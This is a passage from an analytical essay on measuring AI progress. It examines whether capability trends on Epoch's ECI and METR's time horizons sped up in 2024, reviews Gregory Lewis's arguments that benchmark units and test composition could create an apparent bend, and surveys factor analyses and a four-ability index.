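The time horizon has the same problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to it equally well. Those fits use only METR's current set of measurements, which contains few early models. Adding the models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produces a visible kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly. A change of pace around 2024 is therefore much easier to see than the shape of progress since. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits another curve to the time horizon, with one component for base models and one for reasoning. The curve stays close to METR's exponential trend until July 2026 and then levels off. But it has more adjustable parameters than METR's trend, so its closer fit to past data isn't strong evidence for the plateau.

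WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted progress on it best. Epoch attributes this to WeirdML's unusually restricted setting, where models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of work. If this explanation is right, the 2024 speed-up occurred on the tasks and under the working conditions that developers trained for, and may not have extended to others.

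Epoch also gives a simpler explanation. WeirdML has only about a year of results for models from before the reasoning era, so the test had little statistical power and could easily have missed a real change. Suppose the earlier models improved by 6 points a year, and we have five of them, evenly spaced over one year, each with a typical random error of 3 points. The standard error of the estimated slope is then about 3.8 points a year. An estimate of zero would not be unusual, nor would one of 13, which is close to the pace of reasoning models on the ECI. Spreading the same five models over two years would halve the standard error.

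*WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, converts the benchmark's results into time horizons. It fits a single exponential trend from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and finds that the horizon doubled every 4.8 months, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.8. Language models estimated how long each task would take a person, because the author couldn't afford to pay people to do the tasks.

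The individual values fit a jump better than a lasting speedup. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizon grew from 24 minutes to 1.9 hours, doubling about every five and a half months. It then more than tripled in under three months, to 6.2 hours with o1-preview. It didn't reach 37.7 hours until February 2026, doubling every six and a half months. The intervals are wide (Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs from 59 minutes to 3.5 hours), so the apparent slowdown may be noise. Still, these figures don't show the steeper slope that Epoch found on the other three measures.

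### Checking the slopes

The third analysis, from September 2026, returned to the ECI alone, with several more months of data. Epoch AI fitted one line to the 10 record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 onwards and another to the 13 record-setting reasoning models. The non-reasoning frontier rose by 6 points a year and the reasoning frontier by 14. Because the ECI's unit is arbitrary, Epoch AI advises comparing slopes with each other, and the reasoning slope is a little over twice the non-reasoning one.

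Anyone can check these rates roughly by taking the first and last model in each group:

| | First model | Last model | Gain | Time | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | GPT-4, March 2023: 126.19 | GPT-4.5, February 2025: 137.63 | 11.44 | 1.96 years | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.64 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026: 162.48 | 25.84 | 1.74 years | 14.9 |

Epoch describes the advance of reasoning models as linear, and a similar check supports that. The frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. These figures cover only public models. METR's estimate of a further speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025 also includes unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses that estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

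The figure of 6 points a year is less reliable, because non-reasoning models didn't advance steadily. Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's long lead in February 2024, scored 126.51, only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 had scored almost a year earlier. Over the following year, up to GPT-4.5, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 11.1 points. Reasoning models improved only about a third faster than that.

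Which comparison is fairer depends on whether GPT-4 was far ahead of its time. If it was, the lull offset an early jump, and a longer period gives a better idea of the normal pace. In the first analysis's data, the rise from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4.5 was 6.3 points a year, close to Epoch's figure, although the GPT-3.5 estimate is one of the uncertain early ones. The twofold speed-up therefore seems reasonable as a comparison of multi-year averages. Reasoning training alone doesn't explain it, since about half a year of faster progress came before o1-preview and o1-mini.

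The lull also helps explain why the first analysis put the breakpoint in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was out. Another reason is that its two lines had to meet. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, Epoch's line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for other models. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. Because the first analysis couldn't represent a jump in September, it had to start the steep line months earlier to reach the right height. We would therefore expect an early breakpoint even if the real change came with the reasoning models.

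Reasoning models did not clearly stand out from non-reasoning models until the full version of o1 in December 2024. Epoch calculated a range that should contain the score of the next record-setting non-reasoning model nine times out of ten. In mid-September 2024 the range was about 127 to 138, so o1-mini, at 136.6, fell within it. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December, when the top of the range was about 139.

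Some of these numbers depend on how Epoch sorted models into reasoning and non-reasoning. It classed everything up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, except seven models it listed by name, and everything later as reasoning. This rule is crude, but it affects the slopes only if it puts a record-setting model in the wrong group. All three analyses used the older, least-squares version of the ECI, which Epoch has since replaced (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

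Evidence about the cause also comes from OpenAI's published figures on how well its base models predict text, before further training teaches them to follow instructions or reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. This fits Epoch's account of 2024. However, the test used only a small amount of text, and a change in how newer models split text into pieces may have affected the comparison.

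### How fast the time horizon doubles

METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) originally found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They added that the trend might have sped up in 2024, when they had only a few models to judge by. In January 2026 METR published new measurements, called Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks in place of 170 and more than twice as many tasks that take people at least eight hours. METR (2026) gives these doubling times:

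| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date moves later, as expected if progress were accelerating. Because the periods overlap, these figures understate the difference between earlier and recent progress. The average since 2019, one doubling every 196 days, includes the fast recent years, so progress before 2024 must have been slower than that. The lull after GPT-4 also affects the figures. On the new tasks, GPT-4's horizon grew only from 3.5 minutes in the March 2023 version to 3.6 in the November version, so a trend that starts in 2024 leaves out most of a year in which the horizon barely changed.

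The first row is identical in both versions because METR didn't run its oldest models on the new tasks and kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Among the models it did measure again, time horizons mostly fell for early models and rose for later ones. The March 2023 GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's on the original tasks and 61 times as long on the new ones.

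The models hadn't changed, so most of that difference came from the choice of tasks, and some from random variation between runs. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The doubling time since 2023 changed by about a fifth as a result, which is within the original margin of error (129 to 211 days). That change is smaller than the acceleration Epoch found in the time horizon, but large enough to make the exact size of that acceleration uncertain. Some critics suspect that a shared flaw in how people build tests caused the break in both the ECI and the time horizon.

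METR still draws a single exponential trend. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* justifies this with a March 2025 comparison in which an exponential fitted the data since 2019 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. That comparison ended only six months after the first reasoning models came out, and it didn't include a trend with a break. Later models' horizons are also harder to measure, because METR timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on the current tasks.

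## Could the 2024 speed-up come from the tests rather than the models?

Part of the speed-up could come from the tests. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis argues that the ECI and time-horizon trends may both have bent in 2024 because of how their tests fit together. His general argument, that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, is strong, but it applies equally to every year, so it doesn't explain why the trend changed in 2024. He explains the timing with a second argument, about the tests that appeared from 2024 onwards, but calls the evidence for it "far from conclusive".

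### Where the ECI's units come from

A steeper ECI trend means faster progress only if an ECI point represents the same amount of progress at every level, as Epoch AI assumes. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the ECI.

The units of capability come from the link function, the curve that converts the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. On the simple logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% takes the same increase in capability as going from 73% to 88%. On a straight line, which Ho and colleagues found fits equally well, the first increase is about 1.5 times the second.

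Lewis thinks this choice matters little for the broad picture. As a check, he replaced each model's ECI with its rank, which discards the distances between models, and found a correlation of about 0.97 between the two. But a straight line has a correlation of about 0.99 with a line whose slope doubles halfway along, so two scales can be this closely correlated even if the pace of progress doubles on only one of them.

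Ranks also show what goes wrong when a scale lacks equal units. Suppose a company has a much better model ready. Releasing only that model raises the top rank by one, but releasing a hundred intermediate versions first raises it by about a hundred, which makes the same improvement look like an unprecedented burst of progress.

Lewis is more worried about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the same scores could fit either steady or accelerating progress. Suppose models in successive years have abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Relabelling those abilities 2, 4, 8 and 16 turns steady progress into accelerating progress without changing any scores, but it changes the shape of the curves. On a test where the first three models score 27%, 50% and 73%, the 27% and 73% points were each one unit from the middle.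 After the relabelling, the 27% point is two units below the middle and the 73% point is four units above.

The logistic curve is symmetrical, so the first set of labels fits the scores better under a method that uses that curve. If each benchmark's curve can be lopsided in its own way, both sets fit equally well. Mokken scaling, a method from psychometrics (the study of mental tests), drops the shared shape and assumes only that scores don't fall as ability rises. It gives the order of the test-takers but not the distances between them.

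*A benchmark is a sensor* reports that the logistic curve fits the benchmarks it examined fairly well, but the curve's simple assumption about noise fails near the ends. In its example, a score of 50% on the private questions in FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The second estimate depends heavily on the exact shape of the curve near its top, where the data are least informative.

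### The comparison with IQ and school tests

Human testing has the same problem. In a classic IQ test, the designers rank people by total score and then fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition, not because anyone measured the two differences in intelligence and found them equal. IQ is still useful because people with higher scores tend to do better at school and at work, but its usefulness depends mostly on the order of the scores.

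School tests are a closer match, because researchers who measure how quickly children learn link tests for different ages into one long scale, much as Epoch links benchmarks. Lewis calls this notoriously difficult. Depending on the linking method, the same children can seem to learn faster each year or more slowly, and there is little evidence to show which is true. These researchers may also have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the ECI. Most of those models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

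Ho and colleagues found that, on their scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. They suggest that this mismatch arose because there were more notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and because the data on early models are sparse. Lewis's simpler explanation is that nothing in the method makes its units correspond to how impressive a step is.

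The slopes in Epoch AI's methodology differ too much between benchmarks for a unit of ability to have a fixed meaning. If all benchmarks had the same slope, an extra unit would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on each one. Chess ratings work like this, since a 100-point lead gives about a 64% chance of winning at any level.

Even a perfect set of tests would only measure how well models answer test questions. Lewis points out that a model that beats another at competitive programming 99.9% of the time has odds of winning of about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't make it a thousand times better at programming.

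Barrett, in *Does it Matter if Psychological Attributes Do Not Vary as Quantities?*, says that whether unequal units matter depends on how precise people need the score to be. Choosing the better of two AI models requires only their order. Claiming that progress sped up by 85% requires far more precision, and claiming that it sped up at all requires something in between. Unequal units could explain the whole speed-up only if an ECI point above roughly 130 represented about half as much capability as a point below it.

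Lewis accepts that people can often roughly compare the sizes of steps without a proper scale. In his example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. A twofold change is harder to judge by intuition, so we need a reason to think the units shrank around 2024.

### New tests from 2024 onwards

Lewis's reason is that many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. Using Epoch's published code, he found that the newer benchmarks had on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of the older ones. The ratio rose to about 2 when he removed the ridge penalty, which holds the discrimination estimates down.

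A change in discrimination can make a straight trend appear to bend. Suppose one model comes out each year, and ability rises by one unit a year. The first three models take an old test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. The last three take a new test with a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 1.5. An analyst wrongly assumes that both slopes are 1.

| Year | True ability | Old test | New test | Analyst's estimate |
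|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27% | | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 73% | 18% | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | | 50% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | | 82% | 6 |

The third model scored 18% on the new test, which the analyst interprets as 1.5 units below the test's difficulty. That puts the difficulty at 4.5 instead of 4, which also raises the capability estimates for the later models. Estimated progress rises from 1 unit a year to 1.5 when the tests change, even though the models kept improving at the same rate.

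The ECI is less prone to this error because it estimates each benchmark's slope from the data, which requires at least two models that took both tests. If the second model had also taken the new test, it would have scored about 5%. The old test puts the second and third models one unit apart, and the new test would put them 1.5 units apart, so the new test must be 1.5 times as steep. Correcting for this puts the estimates back on a straight line.

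The correction is fragile, though, because the models used to link old tests to new ones often score near zero on the new tests. If the second model had answered 8% of the questions correctly instead of 5%, the estimated slope would have been close to 1, and the false bend would have returned.

The ridge penalty could also leave some of the difference uncorrected. If the newer benchmarks are really twice as steep as the older ones but the index treats them as 1.5 times as steep, steady progress in the simple example would seem to speed up by about a third. That matters, but it is well short of the near-doubling that Epoch found. Estimates without the penalty are also noisier, so the true ratio may be less than 2.

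The figure of 1.5 can't show by itself that the trend is wrong, because the ECI has already taken that part of the difference into account. Lewis acknowledges that his data would look the same if benchmarks had become more discriminating and the index had handled it correctly. He also gives a more mundane explanation for the pattern. Most of the tested models are recent, and benchmarks that are much too easy or too hard for them may have low estimated slopes simply because the scores sit near the minimum or maximum.

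His other, smaller caveats are that the division at the start of 2024 is arbitrary and that he had to look up some benchmarks' release dates himself.

A change in what the tests cover would be harder to correct than a change in steepness. Suppose models have two abilities, knowledge and reasoning, and both improve by 1 unit a year until 2024. After that, reasoning improves by 2 units a year and knowledge still improves by 1. An index that covers only knowledge shows no speed-up. The growth of an index that weights both equally rises from 1 unit a year to 1.5, and the growth of one that switches from knowledge tests to reasoning tests in 2024 rises from 1 to 2.

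Lewis describes this as the index's axis rotating towards the models' strengths. A single capability number can't represent that rotation properly, but an index with several abilities might, such as the one in *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*. In this version of the argument, the tests exaggerate a real speed-up in reasoning, and the mistake is to treat it as a speed-up in everything. Epoch AI's caution about tasks that are hard to check shows that it partly agrees.

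Lewis also notes that a rotating axis isn't necessarily a fault, because the abilities that matter most may depend more on reasoning as models improve. An index that gave more weight to reasoning would then reflect that change.

### Two Claude models and the time horizon

Lewis shows that using the time horizon does little to solve the problem of arbitrary units, even though minutes are a fixed unit. METR measured a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, which was released less than three months later. If capability were proportional to the horizon in minutes, this gain of 426 minutes would be a bigger advance than all the progress in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

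On a logarithmic scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is much more ordinary. It amounts to 1.3 doublings, compared with about 6.4 between the original GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. On the ECI, Epoch AI's data show Opus 4.6 scoring 5 points more than Opus 4.5, which scored nearly 24 points more than GPT-4. On both scales, the step between the two Claude models is about a fifth of the rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

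The example uses two noisy measurements, and Lewis says that Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend. At the 80% horizon, the update was only about 40% as large as everything before it. But regardless of the models, whenever a quantity more than doubles, the latest increase is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

He suggests that the exponential growth reflects how the time people need for a task grows exponentially as it becomes harder relative to their ability. A mathematics doctoral student might answer in an hour an exam question that would take most people weeks with a textbook, but few would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it timed on the same tasks, which came from maintaining METR's code. If a task's length depends that much on who does it, the logarithm of the time horizon probably tracks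 ability more closely than the horizon itself.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *General capability* objected that taking the logarithm produces a straight line, so there is nothing left to explain. Lewis replied that choosing a convenient axis for a chart doesn't settle whether capability rises in proportion to the horizon or to its logarithm. That choice strongly affects whether people call progress exponential, but it doesn't affect the change in 2024, because Epoch found its 40% acceleration in the logarithm of the horizon.

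To explain that change, Lewis looks at METR's tasks. About a quarter are very short tasks called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), and most of the rest come from a set of longer tasks called HCAST. When Lewis plotted the share of tasks that the best models completed, progress sped up at around 25%, where models had completed nearly all the SWAA tasks and were starting to complete HCAST tasks.

Longer tasks may separate models more sharply because they combine many steps. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task 35% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A modest gain in reliability on each step therefore raises the score a lot. Unlike the ECI, METR's formula can't correct for this, because it has a slope for each AI model but none for each set of tasks.

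Lewis found several signs of such a difference. METR's curve predicts more success on short tasks than models achieve, and the trend in METR's original paper was steeper when it used only HCAST tasks. Paradoxically, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% time horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

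This is good evidence that one curve doesn't fit both sets of tasks, but the effect on the trend may be small. A fall of a quarter is about 0.4 doublings, or less than two months of progress at METR's recent rates. Steepness alone also doesn't move the point where METR's curve crosses 50%. A difference in discrimination therefore bends the trend in raw scores directly, but it bends the horizon trend only as much as the poor fit shifts the horizon estimates.

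If Lewis is right about both measures, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real speed-up than it seems. Each would have combined an easier, less discriminating set of tests with a harder, more discriminating one, and frontier models would have moved from the first set to the second at about the same time in both.

### Evidence for and against

Epoch's other two measures can help test this. Its mathematics index contains only mathematics tests, so a change from general knowledge to reasoning can't have caused the speed-up there. Epoch also estimated the discrimination, or slope, of individual questions in that index, and set the penalty so that 95% of slopes fell within a factor of ten of the median. That range lets questions differ widely, so a simple change in slope should have had little effect.

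Lewis replies that the mathematics index still moves from old tests to new ones. MATH Level 5 is the only one of Epoch's own components from before 2024, and he estimates that its discrimination is 30–40% lower than that of the later tests. He thinks the bend is smaller than in the ECI, as his theory predicts, but admits he may be seeing what he wants to see. The mathematics index seems to me the strongest evidence against his account, though a shift from school competitions to much harder problems could change which skills matter.

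Epoch found no speed-up on WeirdML, which fits both explanations. For Lewis, WeirdML is a kind of control, because a single benchmark doesn't join old tests to new ones. Epoch attributes the result to the unusual setting or to a lack of early data. WeirdML's low discrimination doesn't favour either explanation. If ability began to rise twice as fast, the log-odds of success would also rise twice as fast on a test with low discrimination, although noise would make the change harder to see.

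The two explanations could be tested on WeirdML by giving models outside tools and more attempts at the same problems. A speed-up should then appear if Epoch is right about the setting, but not if the speed-up elsewhere came from joining tests together.

In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the method recovered a known acceleration, which supports Epoch's case. But the simulations gave each model a single ability, so they can't show what happens when new tests measure one ability more than another. A more relevant simulation would give models two abilities that improve at steady rates, add many reasoning tests partway through, and count how often the method detects an acceleration that isn't there.

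The most direct check would be to refit the ECI using the same benchmarks for the whole period. Lewis didn't do this, because the smaller, noisier dataset could hide a real change of pace. Other options are to choose benchmarks with similar discrimination on both sides of 2024, or to score each model only on tests that existed before it came out. In a discussion with a reader, Lewis guessed that the speed-up would remain with a different link function and would weaken only slightly with older tests. He would count it as strong evidence against the speed-up if it failed such checks, but wouldn't take passing them as proof that it was real.

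It would also help to look at models behind the frontier. A distortion in the scale would affect models whenever they reach a certain level of capability, whereas a new training method becomes available at a particular date. If the units shrink above about 130, weaker models that reach that level a year or two later should seem to speed up as they pass it, even if their training has not changed.

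People who work on these measures seem to accept much of the general criticism. One reader commented on Lewis's essay that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agrees with him. Lewis also thanks Alexander Barry, who heads Epoch AI's capability-tracking team and leads its work on the ECI, for especially thorough criticism of a draft. He notes that such help doesn't imply agreement.

A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is much more likely to show it as linear than the logarithm of the time horizon is, because the ECI draws on more varied data. That variety protects against the quirks of a single test, but not against a change that affects most new tests at once. Benchmark designers all want tests that can separate the best current models, so their choices tend to change in similar ways at the same time.

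### Money and other concrete measures

Lewis would prefer people to ask narrower questions and answer each with evidence specific to it. To judge whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk, he suggests looking at attacks, insurance premiums, reported software flaws, test results and the views of people in the field. Each is imperfect, but a rise in attacks matters even if no one can place it on a scale of capability. Vaintrob recommends similar approaches in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, including tracking milestones and comparing the outputs of older and newer models side by side.

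For AI as a whole, Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary. The amount people will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement, though not how much more capable the model is. Economic measures are also easier to interpret, since a doubling of unemployment would be obviously bad, while few people know whether to worry about an ECI of 300.

These measures also have serious faults. Vaintrob warns that they lag behind and that what they track is harder to measure. People need time to find uses for a new model, so developers may have released several more by the time its effects reach the economic statistics. Lewis suspects that earlier models may already have been good enough to change how programmers work, but that the products and habits needed to use them had not yet developed. In that case, an economic measure would show the change too late, and analysts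 would credit it to the wrong models.

Economic measures can also conflict. Lewis observes that AI companies' revenue and investment are growing roughly exponentially, while effects on employment are still hard to detect. He reports that the time horizon grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and early 2026. Over the same period, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity went from a loss of about 20% to, with many caveats, a gain of up to 20%.

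Revenue also depends on subsidised prices, on AI companies buying from one another, and on how much of the market the leading firms capture. Any of these could raise revenue growth without the models improving faster. Extrapolating revenue can also go badly wrong. The reader who said that specialists agree with Lewis called revenue "a pretty nice number", but pointed out that on its current trend Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

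## Does one number hide differences between kinds of ability?

A single number loses little information about which AI models are better, because a model that does well on one kind of test usually does well on the rest. But it can hide a great deal about the pace of progress, because two abilities can rise together so closely that one number describes both almost perfectly, even when only one is speeding up.

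### The case for combining

In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI measured how closely 15 benchmarks agree on the ranking of AI models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of tests, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI interprets this as a sign of a common factor behind AI capabilities.

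Combining tests also reduces noise. If each test has a typical error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the average of nine tests has a typical error of 1 point. The benefit shrinks when the tests resemble one another. If the nine tests amount to only three independent ones, the typical error is 1.7 points. A pooled index also stays useful for longer than the single tests in it.

Principal component analysis shows how well one number summarizes many test scores. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The second captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. If every pair of 15 tests had a correlation of 0.73, the first component would capture (1 + 14 × 0.73) / 15, or 75%, of the variation.

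Several studies have found that one factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a share of 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70%, though up to three components were larger than random data would produce. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, got 79% from 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, some of which are the same model at different effort settings. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got the highest figure, 90%, but used only 19 models and five benchmarks. He puts the usual share in human cognitive tests at 40–60%.

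### Epoch's "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's own analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the data behind the ECI captures a smaller share of the variation, about half. All its weights are positive and fairly similar, so it works much like an average. The second component is far smaller and only borderline significant, and the rest look like noise. Many scores were missing, and Epoch estimated each one from the five most similar models, so these shares depend partly on the estimation method.

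The second component gives positive weights to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, in which a model takes many steps with tools. It gives negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". A high-scoring model is better at agentic work, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than expected from its general level.

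Epoch AI's later analysis, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found much the same profile in most generations of Claude. The weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of the models' general level.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component, both of which would produce highly correlated scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them at once because customers want them all.

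In the deep world, a speed-up in mathematics would be a good sign that other abilities were speeding up too, whereas in the contingent world it might only show where developers had spent their money. Epoch counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, although that spending could also produce skills that carry over to other tasks.

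### Why high correlations can hide a change of pace

Suppose the best model's reasoning ability in seven successive years is 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10, while its knowledge is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Reasoning improves twice as fast after the fourth year, while knowledge keeps improving at the same rate. Yet the rank correlation between them is 1, the ordinary correlation is 0.99, and the first principal component captures more than 99% of the variation. One number fits these data almost perfectly but hides that only reasoning accelerated.

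The shared rise over time inflates the correlations in real data too, as Epoch AI warns. Krakauer removed this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only the deviations from it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no fall.

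A strong general factor remains among models of similar age, which supports using one number to rank them. This result doesn't show whether different abilities improve at the same rate, because subtracting the trend also removes information about rates.

Krakauer also found signs that the general factor had weakened. On four older benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. However, the later group contained only four models, and some of the tests were close to saturation by then. When scores bunch near the top, noise alone can lower the correlations.

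Zhu's evidence for more than one dimension is stronger, though the effect is small. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three separate factors accounted for 81%. The three factors also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks. They did worse than the average when Zhu used tree-based prediction methods, but those methods were less accurate overall. He concludes that one index captures most of the differences between models but misses some useful structure.

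### Four abilities instead of one

The obvious alternative is a separate index for each field, and Epoch publishes versions of the ECI for mathematics and software. However, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to compare long-term progress, because they take each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index. Suppose models improve twice as fast on mathematics tests as on everything else. The general index has only one capability number per model, so its best fit gives the mathematics tests steeper slopes. When the mathematics index uses those slopes to estimate capability from mathematics scores, they cancel the extra speed, and the index rises at the general pace. The separate mathematics index that Epoch built to study the 2024 speed-up avoids this problem because it uses only mathematics questions.

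The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried a different approach in September 2026, with a version of the ECI that scores each model on four abilities. The lab had been trying to put people on the same scale as AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models do the reverse, so no single scale can rank the two tests by difficulty for both groups.

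From the lab's description, the formula can be written like this:

score = g + (1 − g) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θs are the test-taker's four abilities, and the a's are the positive weights a benchmark gives them. As before, d is difficulty and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, while g is the score from guessing. A strong ability can make up for a weak one because the formula adds them.

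Measuring two abilities separately requires at least two tests that weight them differently. Suppose a test gives the first ability a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5, with a difficulty of 2 and no guessing. A model with abilities of 2 and 0 scores 50%, and so does a model with abilities of 1 and 2. On a second test with the same difficulty but the weights reversed, the first model scores 27% and the second 62%.

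The lab named each of the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on it most exclusively. It then extended the frontier's pace over an 18-month window to estimate when AI would reach various human levels:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Trend at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, all abstract puzzles | Probably past average people; on course to reach domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |
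| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | FrontierMath and science questions from GPQA and WMDP | Probably past every human group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, the Remote Labor Index and GBAEval, all built from long tasks | Level with skilled generalists around August 2026; on course to pass committees of experts by mid-2027, and possibly speeding up |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests | No usable trend, because no frontier model has taken the tests that define it most clearly |

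The lab cautions that the science result mostly reflects breadth of recall, since the tests cover whole fields and no human expert knows them all. It saw no sign of slowing on the three axes it could forecast. But an 18-month window ending in 2026 starts after the first reasoning models came out, so these trends can't show which abilities sped up in 2024.

A model with four abilities predicts scores much better than a model with one. The lab hid scores one at a time and measured how well each version predicted them. The four-ability version beat the single index by about 1,000 ± 33 on a scale that rises with the probability a version gives to the hidden scores. But the data included nine groups of people and the puzzles that people find easy, so some of the gain may come from differences between people and AI rather than among AI models.

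The weaknesses are serious. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes.

The lab therefore added two priors. The first fixes the order of some human groups, such as placing experts at or above skilled generalists on every axis. The second nudges each new release in a model family above the previous one, with a larger nudge when the releases are further apart in time. All the runs agreed on the axes only when both priors were used. The second prior makes sense for estimating a poorly tested model's abilities, but it is awkward for a study of pace because, where data are thin, the estimated progress comes from the prior itself.

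Even then, four of the ten runs reached a different solution that fitted the scores equally well. The main difference is that it places the human groups much lower on the agentic axis. Under this solution, AI will soon pass every human group at agentic work, but the best models are still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

The frontier's recent position barely changes between the two solutions, so the recent trend seems more reliable than the comparisons with people. But 18 older or smaller models also move on the agentic axis, including nine from 2022 and 2023 that move up. Comparing progress before and after 2024 on this axis would therefore depend partly on those uncertain early values.

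### Time horizons in different fields

Time horizons can also be compared across fields, because they all use the same unit, human working time. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine benchmarks and found doubling times ranging from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median of about 4 months. The horizon grows about 28-fold in a year at the fastest rate, 8-fold at the median, and 1.6-fold at the slowest.

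METR now summarises that work as showing similar exponential trends in other domains but different absolute horizons. The trends are similar in shape but not in speed, since the slowest doubling time was nearly seven times the fastest. METR expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model might manage tasks that take people hours in one job but only tasks that take them seconds in another.

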